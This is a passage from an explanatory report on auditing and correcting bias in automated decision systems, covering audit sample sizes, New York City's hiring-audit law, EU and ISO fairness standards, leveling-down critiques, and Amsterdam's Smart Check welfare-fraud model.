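Where there is no certificate and no readable rule, the auditor has to estimate the gap from decisions. Suppose a random sample shows that a lender accepts 60% of A and 55% of B. With $n$ decisions from each group, the standard error of the 5-point gap is

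$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{n}+\frac{0.55\times0.45}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. The table also gives the ratio of the two acceptance rates, for comparison with the 80% guideline.

| Decisions per group | Gap (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 points (0.7 to 9.3) | 0.92 (0.85 to 0.99) |
| 100 | 5 points (−8.7 to 18.7) | 0.92 (0.72 to 1.16) |

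With 1,000 decisions per group, the auditor can be fairly sure that the lender favors group A but can't tell whether the gap is trivial or serious. With 100, the auditor can't tell which group the lender favors or whether it meets the 80% guideline. Estimating the gap to within one percentage point would take about 18,700 decisions per group.

A large sample from one group doesn't make up for a small one from the other. With 1,000 decisions from group A and 100 from group B, the margin of error is 10.2 points, compared with 13.7 when both groups have 100.

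The burden of proof also affects whether a lender benefits from a small audit. If the lender only has to report that the audit found no statistically significant gap, it can usually do so truthfully with 100 decisions per group, because few audits of that size would find one. If it has to show that its gap is below 5 percentage points, it needs about 740 decisions per group, even when the observed gap is exactly zero.

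### Auditing with and without access to the model

Outsiders can sometimes detect a disparity without the company's help. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes a study by the campaign group Global Witness of who saw job advertisements on Facebook. In France, women made up 93% of the audience for preschool teaching jobs and 6% for mechanics' jobs, though neither advertisement targeted a gender. Dutch and French equality bodies ruled in 2025 that the system was discriminatory. Meta, Facebook's owner, had argued that its algorithms simply look for the people most interested in what an advertiser offers, and it rejected the French ruling. The study established the disparity, but the parties disputed its cause and whether it was justified.

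Outcome audits can also miss disparities that cancel out. Suppose half of each group lives in the north, and the lender accepts 80% of A and 40% of B there, but 40% of A and 80% of B in the south. It accepts 60% of each group overall, so an audit of the totals finds no disparity. *Pre- and Post- Fairness Processing for Black-Box Classifiers* proposes an auditing method that looks for any subset of people within which decisions still depend on the group. It treats the classifier as a black box, so the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The search can cover only subsets that a computer can pick out from a finite sample. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 combinations, so 2,000 applicants would average about two in each.

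Fuller access helps most with questions about cause. An auditor with the code and data can retrain the model without the fairness penalty, see which decisions change, and look for features that act as proxies. Access to the live service matters because companies retrain models, move thresholds and connect new data sources, so the deployed system can come to differ from the audited one even if no one means to deceive. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, can show that the model on the server is identical to the one the auditor tested, but the auditor needs a sample of real decisions to check whether every applicant's data goes through that model and whether the company applies the thresholds it declared.

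### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is one of the first laws to require bias audits. An employer may not use an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analyzed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024.

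The law requires statistics on outcomes. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor reports the selection rate for each sex and racial group, along with the group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio. An auditor can't tell from these figures whether the developer changed the data, the training or the outputs. The figures also don't include whether candidates were qualified, so they can't be used to test equal opportunity.

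If a tool scores candidates, the auditor reports the share of each group above the median score, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose the example lender's scores came from a hiring tool. The median is 0.5, and 60% of A and 40% of B score above it, so the reported impact ratio is 0.67. An employer who interviews only people with 0.8 would select 40% of A and 20% of B, for an actual impact ratio of 0.5. An employer who re-ranked the list and interviewed equal shares of both groups would have an actual ratio of 1. Both would still publish 0.67, because the audit of a scoring tool can't detect anything an employer does after the model has scored people, including all post-processing of the scores.

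It is also hard to tell whose decisions the audits describe. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. Some employers' reports on tools from one vendor, HireVue, appeared to repeat the same underlying results. Auditors may use test data when there isn't enough historical data, and 16% of the reports did so. At least one audit filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator. Most audits didn't say when the tool was first used, and without version numbers Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between one year's audit and the next.

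Missing group data was the most widespread problem. Some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assigning all $x$ unknown applicants to one group $a$, and assuming that the tool had rejected or selected every one of them:

$$\frac{\text{selected}_a}{\text{applied}_a+x}\;\le\;\text{selection rate}_a\;\le\;\frac{\text{selected}_a+x}{\text{applied}_a+x}$$

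Suppose an employer selects 600 of 1,000 known applicants from group A and 550 of 1,000 from group B, and doesn't know the group of another 200. The published impact ratio for B would be 0.92. But if all 200 belong to B, its selection rate could be anywhere from 45.8% to 62.5%, depending on how many of them were selected, and its impact ratio from 0.76 to 1.04. In the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme. When they spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

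The published ratios weren't all reassuring either, since 53% of audits included at least one below 0.8. Some of these low ratios are probably due to chance, because an audit that compares many small groups with the group that did best will usually find one. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids the noisiest figures, but it meant that audits often reported no ratio for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

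Enforcement has been weak. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no action by the responsible agency, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller audited the agency in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". It also mentions problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency did little proactive enforcement and reviewed bias audits inadequately, but agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. By November 2026 the agency had a new commissioner and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try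 This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the agency will become more aggressive, but that prediction is about the agency in general, so it is weak evidence about this particular law.

### What technical standards examine

Technical standards cover more of the process. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), which was published that October as TS 12791, requires developers to test three things: the training data, for imbalances and gaps; then the model together with its automated data preparation; and then the whole system, including how people use its output. The tests therefore cover both the dataset and the decisions that follow from it, which might be skewed even if the dataset is balanced. If the training data contain no group labels, developers have to supply them separately for testing where they can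 identify the groups.

The draft also requires organizations to set and justify their tolerances before they test. An organization that sets its tolerance after testing can always choose one that it meets. Organizations must also keep enough logs to monitor the treatments they select, because those treatments "can fail or worsen bias risks".

However, the specification sets no limit on the size of a gap, and it recommends independent audits without requiring them. One item in the draft states that raising decision thresholds tends to give more people a positive outcome, which is backwards unless a high score means something bad. *Standardised bias?*, a critique of European standard-setting, also points out that a technical specification is not a full standard.

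European standards will carry more legal weight. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases and take appropriate measures against them. This requirement rests on much the same assumption as the auditability argument, that the data are a good place to look for bias. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the details. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will check each standard against the Act. If it then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity").

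The outline of the bias standard that Davenport presented in June 2025 was also mostly about data. Its sections on remedies covered reducing bias in raw data and annotations, and reducing the impact of that bias. By 2026 the scope had widened to include bias that results from "algorithm design choices", according to *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the draft's entry at DIN, the German standards body. The entry also defines the bias it covers partly as whatever the provider and deployer don't want according to their own specification, which lets them decide much of what counts as bias.

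Progress on AI standards has been slow despite efforts to speed it up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explained that the two bodies would skip the final vote on an AI standard if the public consultation went well, and save the comments for the next version. The first draft to reach consultation, on quality management, then failed to win enough support and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). A revised version was out by July 2026, when Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed the bias and dataset standards as under development. The bias draft opened for public comment in October.

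According to Napolitano, that draft requires a provider to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a fairness metric for each risk, and set its tolerances before testing. The provider records these in a "bias profile" that forms part of the system's technical documentation. It must test both the data and the outputs, but the draft only recommends testing real-world outcomes. The provider also has to show that the system is acceptable, so a small and inconclusive test shouldn't count in its favor.

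Her main objection is that almost nobody outside the company will see the result. The bias profile goes to the authorities and not to the public, and most providers of high-risk systems in employment, credit, education and welfare assess their own compliance. In New York, the figures are public but reveal little about the system. A European rejected for a loan won't know which fairness criterion the lender chose, and so can't easily challenge the choice. The EU's Ombudswoman raised a similar complaint about the drafting process in November 2026, when she asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

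## Who is made worse off

An auditor can't tell from a model's accuracy and the remaining gap between groups whether a fairness intervention gave anyone a loan. The example lender accepts 60% of group A and 40% of group B. It can reach demographic parity by raising A's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, which lowers A's acceptance rate to 40%, or by lowering B's threshold to 0.4, which raises B's acceptance rate to 60%.

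| | No adjustment | A's threshold raised to 0.6 | B's threshold lowered to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to A | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| Loans to B | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| Borrowers who repay | 700 | 590 | 790 |
| Borrowers who default | 300 | 210 | 410 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 300 | 410 | 210 |
| Gap in acceptance rates | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| Expected accuracy | 70% | 69% | 69% |

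Raising A's threshold and lowering B's both close the gap and lead to 620 wrong decisions, but the first results in 800 loans and the second in 1,200. Raising A's threshold is leveling down, because it takes loans away from 200 people in A, 110 of whom would have repaid, and helps no one in B. Lowering B's threshold is not leveling down, since it lets 200 more people borrow, but it still does harm because about 110 of them default.

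The lender often has a financial reason to level down. If a default loses twice what a repaid loan earns, the lender's profit equals the earnings from 100 repaid loans with no adjustment, 170 if it raises A's threshold and −30 if it lowers B's. Whenever a default costs more than a repaid loan earns, raising A's threshold is the more profitable of the two ways to reach parity. A lender with a group-aware model can make either change at any stage, so which one it makes depends on what the developer optimizes.

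*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) warns that post-processing, though easier to deploy than in-processing, might substantially reduce a lender's profit. But its best post-processing method, reject-option classification, also reduced unfairness more than reweighing did. Some of the lost profit may therefore result from the larger reduction in unfairness rather than from the stage of intervention.

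### The leveling-down objection

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many fairness methods harm people only to make a statistic equal across groups. They use "leveling down" for any loss to a better-off group that wasn't necessary to help another group, even if the other group also gained.

The main example is an imaginary tool that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Developers can reduce those misses by moving some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk" when the tool is unsure about them. This leads to some unnecessary scans, but catching more cancers justifies them. Eventually, further changes would cause too many false alarms. If the method requires equal detection rates, the only remaining option is to move white patients from "high risk" to "low risk" until the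 tool misses the same share of their cancers, which doesn't help any Black patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to the usual objective, which is to close the gap while losing as little accuracy as possible. Changing decisions based on the least certain predictions loses the least accuracy, and both groups contain some of these. With a finely graded score, changing a few decisions in each group loses less accuracy than changing many in one. The optimization therefore makes the better-off group worse off, even if nobody intended it.

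The disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's fell in two tests: Fairlearn's introductory example, which applies the reductions approach to census income data, and IBM's implementation of reweighing on German credit records. These tests don't show whether the advantaged group's losses were avoidable.

Whether the lender has to make group A worse off to help group B depends on whether loans are scarce. Suppose it reaches parity by refusing 100 people in A and accepting 100 more in B. If it has money for only 1,000 loans, each new loan to B has to replace a loan to A. If it has more money, it could have accepted the 100 people in B without refusing the 100 in A. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that scarcity can justify a loss, but point out that a classifier usually has no information about how many loans or places are available.

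Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, provide a real example of leveling down in the strict sense. They used methods from all three stages to adjust a neural network that predicts who has a high income. These are some of their results on the census data:

| Method | Men predicted to have a high income | Women predicted to have a high income | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
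| None | 27.9% | 8.8% | 84.5% |
| Learned fair representations | 17.4% | 17.9% | 81.7% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5% | 14.1% | 83.2% |
| Reject-option classification | 9.3% | 8.8% | 82.3% |

All three methods came close to parity with similar accuracy, but reject-option classification removed two thirds of the men's positive predictions and left the women's rate unchanged. The standard version of this method also gives favorable decisions to disadvantaged people near the threshold, so the unchanged rate suggests that this version acted only on men. The result is therefore better evidence that an implementation's effects can go unnoticed than that post-processing is flawed.

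Philosophers raised the moral objection before machine learning existed. They pointed out that someone who values equality for its own sake must see some good in abolishing public housing, since nobody would then have more of it than anyone else. Equality achieved this way can also be insulting, as it was when Jackson, Mississippi closed all its public swimming pools after a court ordered the city to desegregate them. The Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black and white residents had the same access to pools, but the closure made the city's contempt for its Black residents plain.

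Defenders of leveling down have several replies. Few egalitarians value only equality, so few would defend abolishing public housing. Some advantages should also be removed. If a college spends lavishly on men's sports and can't afford to do the same for women, a fair budget has to cut spending on the men. Leveling down can also be a protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry, in order to hasten their right to marry. A developer could similarly limit a model's accuracy for well-served customers until it worked acceptably for everyone.

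Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such reasons can justify leveling down but think they rarely apply to machine learning, because developers seldom give any reason. This is a fair criticism of how developers work but a less persuasive claim about what they could justify, since jobs and university places are scarce and some groups have undeserved advantages in competing for them.

### Minimum standards and worst-group accuracy

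Their alternative is to replace equality with a minimum standard. If $r_g$ is a rate that benefits group $g$, such as its acceptance rate, and $m$ is the lowest acceptable level, the developer solves

$$\min_f\;\text{error}(f)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad r_g(f)\ge m\;\text{ for every group } g$$

Lowering A's rate never helps satisfy this constraint. With a minimum acceptance rate of 40%, the example lender changes nothing. With a minimum of 50%, it accepts half of B's applicants who score 0.45, which leaves a 10-point gap and an accuracy of 69.5%. With a minimum of 60%, it closes the gap without refusing anyone it accepted before.

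Mittelstadt and colleagues demonstrated this on the census data using group-specific thresholds. As they raised the minimum, the women's rate of positive predictions rose until it reached the men's, and then both rose together. They plotted results for the training data because the test data were noisier, so the demonstration confirms the logic of the method but doesn't show how well it works on new people. For a given gap, the method typically loses more accuracy than an ordinary equality constraint.

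Somebody still has to choose the minimum rate $m$, which some consider an advantage because it forces a discussion of how much harm is acceptable. The larger problem is that a high rate isn't always a benefit. Under a minimum acceptance rate, for example, a loan that ends in default counts as a success. Meeting a minimum rate also usually requires different thresholds for different groups, which the law often forbids in hiring and lending.

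Another alternative judges a model by its worst-served group:

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;\text{error}_g(f)$$

Minimizing the worst group's error rate doesn't reward making results worse for a better-off group. But the example lender already has the lowest possible error rate in each group, 30%, so this rule would leave its decisions and the 20-point gap unchanged. If the lender instead maximized the worst group's true positive rate, the best rule would be to accept everyone. Worst-group measures protect people from a bad classifier, but developers still have to decide which errors matter.

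### Different results for images and tables

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) found that fairness methods for image classifiers can make both groups worse off, not only the better-served one. The study compared accuracy for people labeled male and everyone else in CelebA, a collection of face photographs with labels such as "eyeglasses". Every existing fairness method tested, including oversampling, adversarial training and fairness penalties, lowered accuracy for both groups on average across 13 labels. The gaps shrank because the better-served group lost more.

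The explanation starts from the difference between errors on training images and errors on new ones. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so the gap on new images comes almost entirely from how badly it generalizes to each group:

$$\text{gap}\approx|V_A-V_B|$$

where $V$ is a group's additional error on new images. A penalty that measures the gap on the training images has almost nothing to correct, because both groups' errors are close to zero there. Meanwhile, anything that damages the network in general can narrow the gap on new images. In the extreme, a classifier that guesses at random has equal error rates in every group.

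Zietlow and colleagues had more success with a method that generated synthetic images for whichever group had the lowest accuracy on held-out data. In a test with four groups, defined by sex and by whether the label applied, it raised the worst group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In a smaller test with two groups, accuracy rose slightly for both, by only a quarter of a percentage point for the worst group, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A team that looked only at this gap would have rejected the model.

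The evidence links this harm to large models and to developers who measure fairness on data the model has already memorized. Changes to the data and to training both failed, so neither stage is clearly responsible. These results aren't good evidence about thresholds that a developer sets on held-out images.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, looked for the same effect in tabular data and didn't find it. They tested eight methods from all three stages on 44 tasks, which combined five datasets with four types of model, and ran each test 20 times. The ranges below cover the 32 tasks with a single group attribute and run from the method with the fewest large changes to the one with the most.

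| Change after the intervention | Share of tasks with a large effect |
|---|---|
| Higher selection rate for the disadvantaged group | 37.5% to 84.4% |
| Higher true positive rate for the disadvantaged group | 21.9% to 87.5% |
| Lower selection rate for the advantaged group | 31.3% to 62.5% |
| Lower true positive rate for the advantaged group | 25.0% to 62.5% |

Interventions that reduced the gap more also tended to bring larger gains for one group and larger losses for the other. All eight methods showed this general pattern, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the stage of intervention. Chen and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those for images because the models didn't memorize their training data. The average training error was 9%, and the effects on each group were similar in the training and test data.

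"Large" is misleading here because it refers to Cliff's delta, which measures how consistently the adjusted runs differ from the unadjusted ones. A change of one percentage point counts as large if it occurs in almost every run. The average changes were modest. Reweighing lowered the advantaged group's selection rate from 48.9% to 44.6% and raised the disadvantaged group's from 34.8% to 38.5%.

The gains and losses don't have to balance, although Chen and colleagues call the pattern "zero-sum". Equalized-odds post-processing raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate by 4.4 points on average and lowered the other group's by 2.4, while adversarial debiasing produced a gain of 0.6 and a loss of 2.6. These tasks had no limit on the number of favorable predictions, so the methods caused the losses.

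One proposed alternative is to apply MirrorFair, which combines a model trained on the original data with one trained on an altered copy, only to the disadvantaged group. The advantaged group keeps its original predictions, so it can't lose anything. Compared with applying MirrorFair to everyone, the disadvantaged group's selection rate was about the same in 31 of 32 tasks, and accuracy was about the same in 28. The overall selection rate was one point higher. But the gap in selection rates between the groups was significantly larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one, so a developer who ranked models by this gap would usually reject the version that hurt fewer people.

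They also tried lowering the disadvantaged group's threshold until its selection rate matched the advantaged group's original rate, as the example lender does when it accepts 60% of B. This was less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 tasks. Closing the gap completely without lowering the advantaged group's selection rate can therefore mean less accurate predictions. Both alternatives also face the legal obstacles to group-specific rules.

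### Whose decisions change

Equally fair models can produce different decisions about the same person, which group averages don't show. The example lender has one best rule before it adds a fairness constraint. Once it requires parity, accepting 40% of each group is as accurate as accepting 60% of each group. The choice between these rules changes the decision for 400 of the 2,000 applicants, and the data provide no reason to prefer either one.

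Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, found that this also happens with real data. They trained several random forests to predict students' performance, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the random choices during training. The original models mostly agreed about each student. After a fairness intervention, the adjusted models agreed about roughly half of the students, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin flip. The models had similar accuracy and fairness scores, so those scores would not have revealed the disagreement.

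In principle, equally accurate models can disagree about every person. If ten models are each wrong about a different 10% of people, all are 90% accurate, but everyone receives a wrong prediction from one of them. The models can also have equal accuracy in each group. Long and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of several models, and they prove that the probability of two such averages disagreeing falls exponentially as each includes more models. Averaging makes the decision more repeatable, but a person who is denied a loan still may not get a good reason.

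Krco and colleagues looked at which predictions changed. Of all the people whose prediction changed under at least one method, fewer than 9% had a changed prediction under every method. This is a demanding test, because a single erratic method can bring the overlap close to zero. The results for repeated runs on the census data are easier to interpret:

| Method | Stage | Predictions changed in an average run | Predictions changed in all ten runs |
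|---|---|---|---|
| Learned fair representations | Pre-processing | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | In-processing | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Reductions approach | In-processing | 18.9% | 0.1% |
| Reject-option classification | Post-processing | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Group-specific thresholds | Post-processing | 8.6% | 8.5% |

The comparison favors post-processing, which looks much more stable, because Krco and colleagues applied both post-processing methods to an existing model but trained new models from scratch for the other methods. Replacing the existing model would also have changed who was near the threshold. The reductions approach often uses a random mixture of classifiers, so its low figure isn't surprising. More than 37% of the changes that approach made on the census data also went in the unhelpful direction, such as removing a woman's favorable prediction.

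They conclude that post-processing is more efficient because it changes fewer predictions. The results for group-specific thresholds support this better than those for reject-option classification, which changed 47.7% of predictions on a Dutch census dataset, more than any other method. The evidence links arbitrary decisions to particular methods and to constraints that can create several equally good models. It doesn't show that one stage is always safer, and equal-opportunity thresholds can also leave decisions to a random draw.

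The stage has a clearer effect on what kind of person benefits. Reject-option classification helps disadvantaged people whose scores are near the threshold, whatever their other features. Adversarial debiasing reduces the influence of features that reveal the group, so it mainly affects people whose features are typical of their group. In an experiment on German credit records with artificially added bias against women, the two methods had similar accuracy and fairness but disagreed about many applicants. Women accepted only under adversarial debiasing had more features in common with other women than did women accepted only under reject-option classification. The difference was statistically significant, but one group had only four cases and the other had 53. A woman with an unusual career might still do better with a lender that adjusts thresholds.

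### Groups that nobody measured

Closing a gap between two groups can open another within one of them. Suppose half of B's applicants are women, and the lender's original rule accepts 200 men and 200 women from B. If 180 of the 200 people in B with a score of 0.45 are men, lowering B's threshold to 0.4 raises the acceptance rate to 76% for B's men and 44% for its women. A and B now have equal acceptance rates, but the rate for men in B is 32 percentage points higher than the rate for women.

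Krco and colleagues checked ten age bands in the census data after adjusting the models for fairness between the sexes. Overall, women received favorable predictions at 90% or more of the men's rate. Among people under 26, women's rate was below 50% of men's for almost every method, and reject-option classification did only slightly better. The methods may have failed to help young women more than they newly harmed them, since the original model's overall ratio was just 36%. Methods from all three stages had this problem, probably because they were targeting an average across all ages.

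Measuring more attributes only partly helps. When Chen and colleagues divided people into four groups by two attributes at once, the least advantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 57 of 84 tests and fell in four. For the second most advantaged group, it rose in 23 tests and fell in 25. They also cite earlier research in which reducing bias on one attribute increased it on others. Any intervention can increase bias on an attribute that its criterion leaves out.

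### After the loan

A loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal would have, and enough defaults can lower a whole group's credit scores. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) found, in a model of this effect, that neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity reliably improves a disadvantaged group's scores, and that both can lower them where lending purely for profit would not.

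The example lender shows how. Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a person's credit score and defaulting takes away 150. A borrower with repayment probability $p$ can then expect a change of

$$75p-150(1-p)=225p-150$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above two thirds. Borrowers with a 0.8 chance of repaying gain 30 points on average, while those with a 0.55 chance lose about 26 and those with a 0.45 chance lose about 49.

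| Rule for group B | Loans to B | Change in B's average credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold of 0.5 | 400 | +0.75 |
| Equal opportunity, with A unchanged | 551 | −6.6 |
| Demographic parity, with A unchanged | 600 | −9.0 |

Raising group A's threshold has the opposite effect. The group's average credit score change rises from +6.75 to +12 points because the lender stops making loans that, on average, lower borrowers' scores. By this measure, leveling down helps the group that loses loans. But a credit score isn't the same as welfare, and a car loan might have let someone keep a job even if they later defaulted.

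The result also depends on accurate scores. If B's applicants with a score of 0.45 really had a 0.7 chance of repaying, the extra loans would raise their credit scores by 7.5 points on average. Liu and colleagues found that fairness criteria do better when the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group. The harm comes from the criterion and the population it applies to, so reweighing, penalties and thresholds that accept the same people have the same delayed effect.

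### The loss of privacy

A method that needs every new applicant's group membership requires more sensitive data than one that needs it only for training. The difference matters most for ethnicity, religion or health, where a data breach could expose people to discrimination elsewhere. This risk depends more on how much access to group data a method needs than on whether it is applied before, during or after training.

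A decision can also reveal a person's group. If the lender lowers B's threshold to 0.4 and keeps A's at 0.5, it lends to everyone in B with a score of 0.45 and to no one in A with that score. A debt collector who knows the rule and a borrower's score could work out the borrower's group. A lottery makes a refusal less revealing, but an acceptance still shows that the person is in B. Any group-aware rule that produces these decisions has the same problem, whether the intervention comes before, during or after training.

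Exact fairness also conflicts with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect a program's output. In its strictest form, any model the program might produce from one dataset must also be possible, however unlikely, from every other dataset of the same size. Every useful model violates equal opportunity on some dataset, so a program that never violates it can produce only useless models, such as one that accepts everyone. Developers can avoid the conflict by tolerating a small fairness gap or a small chance of failure. Long and colleagues also cite research finding that common methods of differentially private training increased disagreement between models about individuals, so protecting privacy can make decisions more arbitrary.

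### The harm of doing nothing

Counting only the people whose decisions change treats the original system as harmless. The example lender already refuses 130 people in A and 170 in B who would have repaid. A list of people harmed by an intervention would omit them, because the lender refused them before it intervened.

Lowering B's threshold gives loans to 90 people who would repay and to 110 who would default. If the harm of wrongly refusing a repayer is $u$ and the harm a default does to the borrower is $v$, the change benefits B's applicants overall when

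$$90u>110v$$

or when a wrongful refusal is at least about 1.2 times as harmful as a default. The answer could differ between a mortgage and a small loan. In cancer screening, missing a case can be fatal while a false alarm usually leads to another test, so leaving a low detection rate alone is much harder to defend.

The original system can also be wrong about what it measures. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of tools that use past health spending as a stand-in for illness when deciding which patients need extra care. Patients from ethnic minorities often have less access to care, so less is spent on them and the tools underestimate how ill they are. Leaving such a tool unadjusted denies care to sick people.

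## What happened when organizations used these methods

Public code gives a rough idea of which stage developers choose. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, searched GitHub for projects that use any of 13 fairness libraries, including IBM's toolkit and Fairlearn. They started with 1,885 candidates and kept 204 that actually used a library. About 70% of these were tutorials or experiments with the software. For the 60 that addressed a specific problem, such as approving credit, the study gives shares of 44.8% for in-processing, 37.9% for pre-processing and 17.2% for post-processing.

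These shares are less certain than their decimals make them look. They add up to about 100%, although one project can use several methods, and they are all multiples of 1/29, so they probably represent 13, 11 and 5 uses out of 29 rather than shares of 60 projects. Another breakdown in the study lists 25 uses of in-processing, 16 of pre-processing and 8 of post-processing. The stages rank in the same order in both breakdowns and by number of research papers, so developers may simply be using what researchers publish and libraries include.

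The sample also leaves out most commercial systems, because companies rarely publish the code they run. Das and colleagues looked only at Python projects and classified them by topic, so a "real-world" project may never have been used to make a decision about anyone. They didn't measure whether the methods worked. The best evidence on that comes from individual cases, and few organizations have published enough for a fair assessment.

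### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation. Caseworkers were already making these decisions, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. An investigator can demand bank statements, summon an applicant or visit their home, and payments may be late in the meantime. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share of them justified. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

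The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender, age and postal code. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual features. But Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom, points to two problems with the data. Past investigators had used subjective judgment to label cases. Also, more than half of the training cases were labeled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened.

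As its fairness criterion, the city chose to equalize the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The original model had these results:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
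| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last two rows show opposite disparities, as in the COMPAS dispute. The model flagged a much larger share of non-Dutch than Dutch applicants among those who didn't warrant investigation, but its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants.

The city's criterion, in the second row, is also weaker than requiring equal false positive rates. Dividing the second row by the third shows that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones didn't warrant investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group's applicants, it would have met the criterion exactly, but it would still have flagged 0.137/0.403, or 34%, of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't warrant investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

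The city tested the original model offline by running it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reassessed the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organizations seldom do, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

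The team knew the project would end unless the bias could be corrected, and it reweighted the training data. Among past applicants whom investigators had judged worth investigating, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among the rest, it did the reverse. The standard reweighing formula produces the same pattern. Reweighting suited a model that left out nationality, because the weights need group data only during training. Group-specific thresholds would have openly held applicants to different standards because of their nationality.

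After reweighting, the retrained model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in offline tests, and in the city's internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and the city hadn't checked whether applicants had children. Among applicants who didn't warrant investigation, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened this difference.

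#### The live pilot

In 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. The city had hoped the model would reduce investigations, but it mostly increased them, and the share that proved justified barely changed. The bias also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Investigations increased because the model was trained on data in which half the cases were suspicious, so it overestimated how many ordinary applications were suspicious. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could have fixed the problem by raising it.

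The reversed bias is harder to explain. The example lender's gap also reversed, but it did so immediately, in the same population used to calculate the standard weights. Amsterdam's weights passed the offline test and then failed on new applicants. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those in the older data, and chance may also have contributed. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the 2.2-point gap would have a margin of error of about 3.1 points. If both rates were twice as high, the gap would be 4.4 points and the margin 4.1. The pilot showed that the city couldn't rely on its offline result, but it may have been too small to measure the new bias well.

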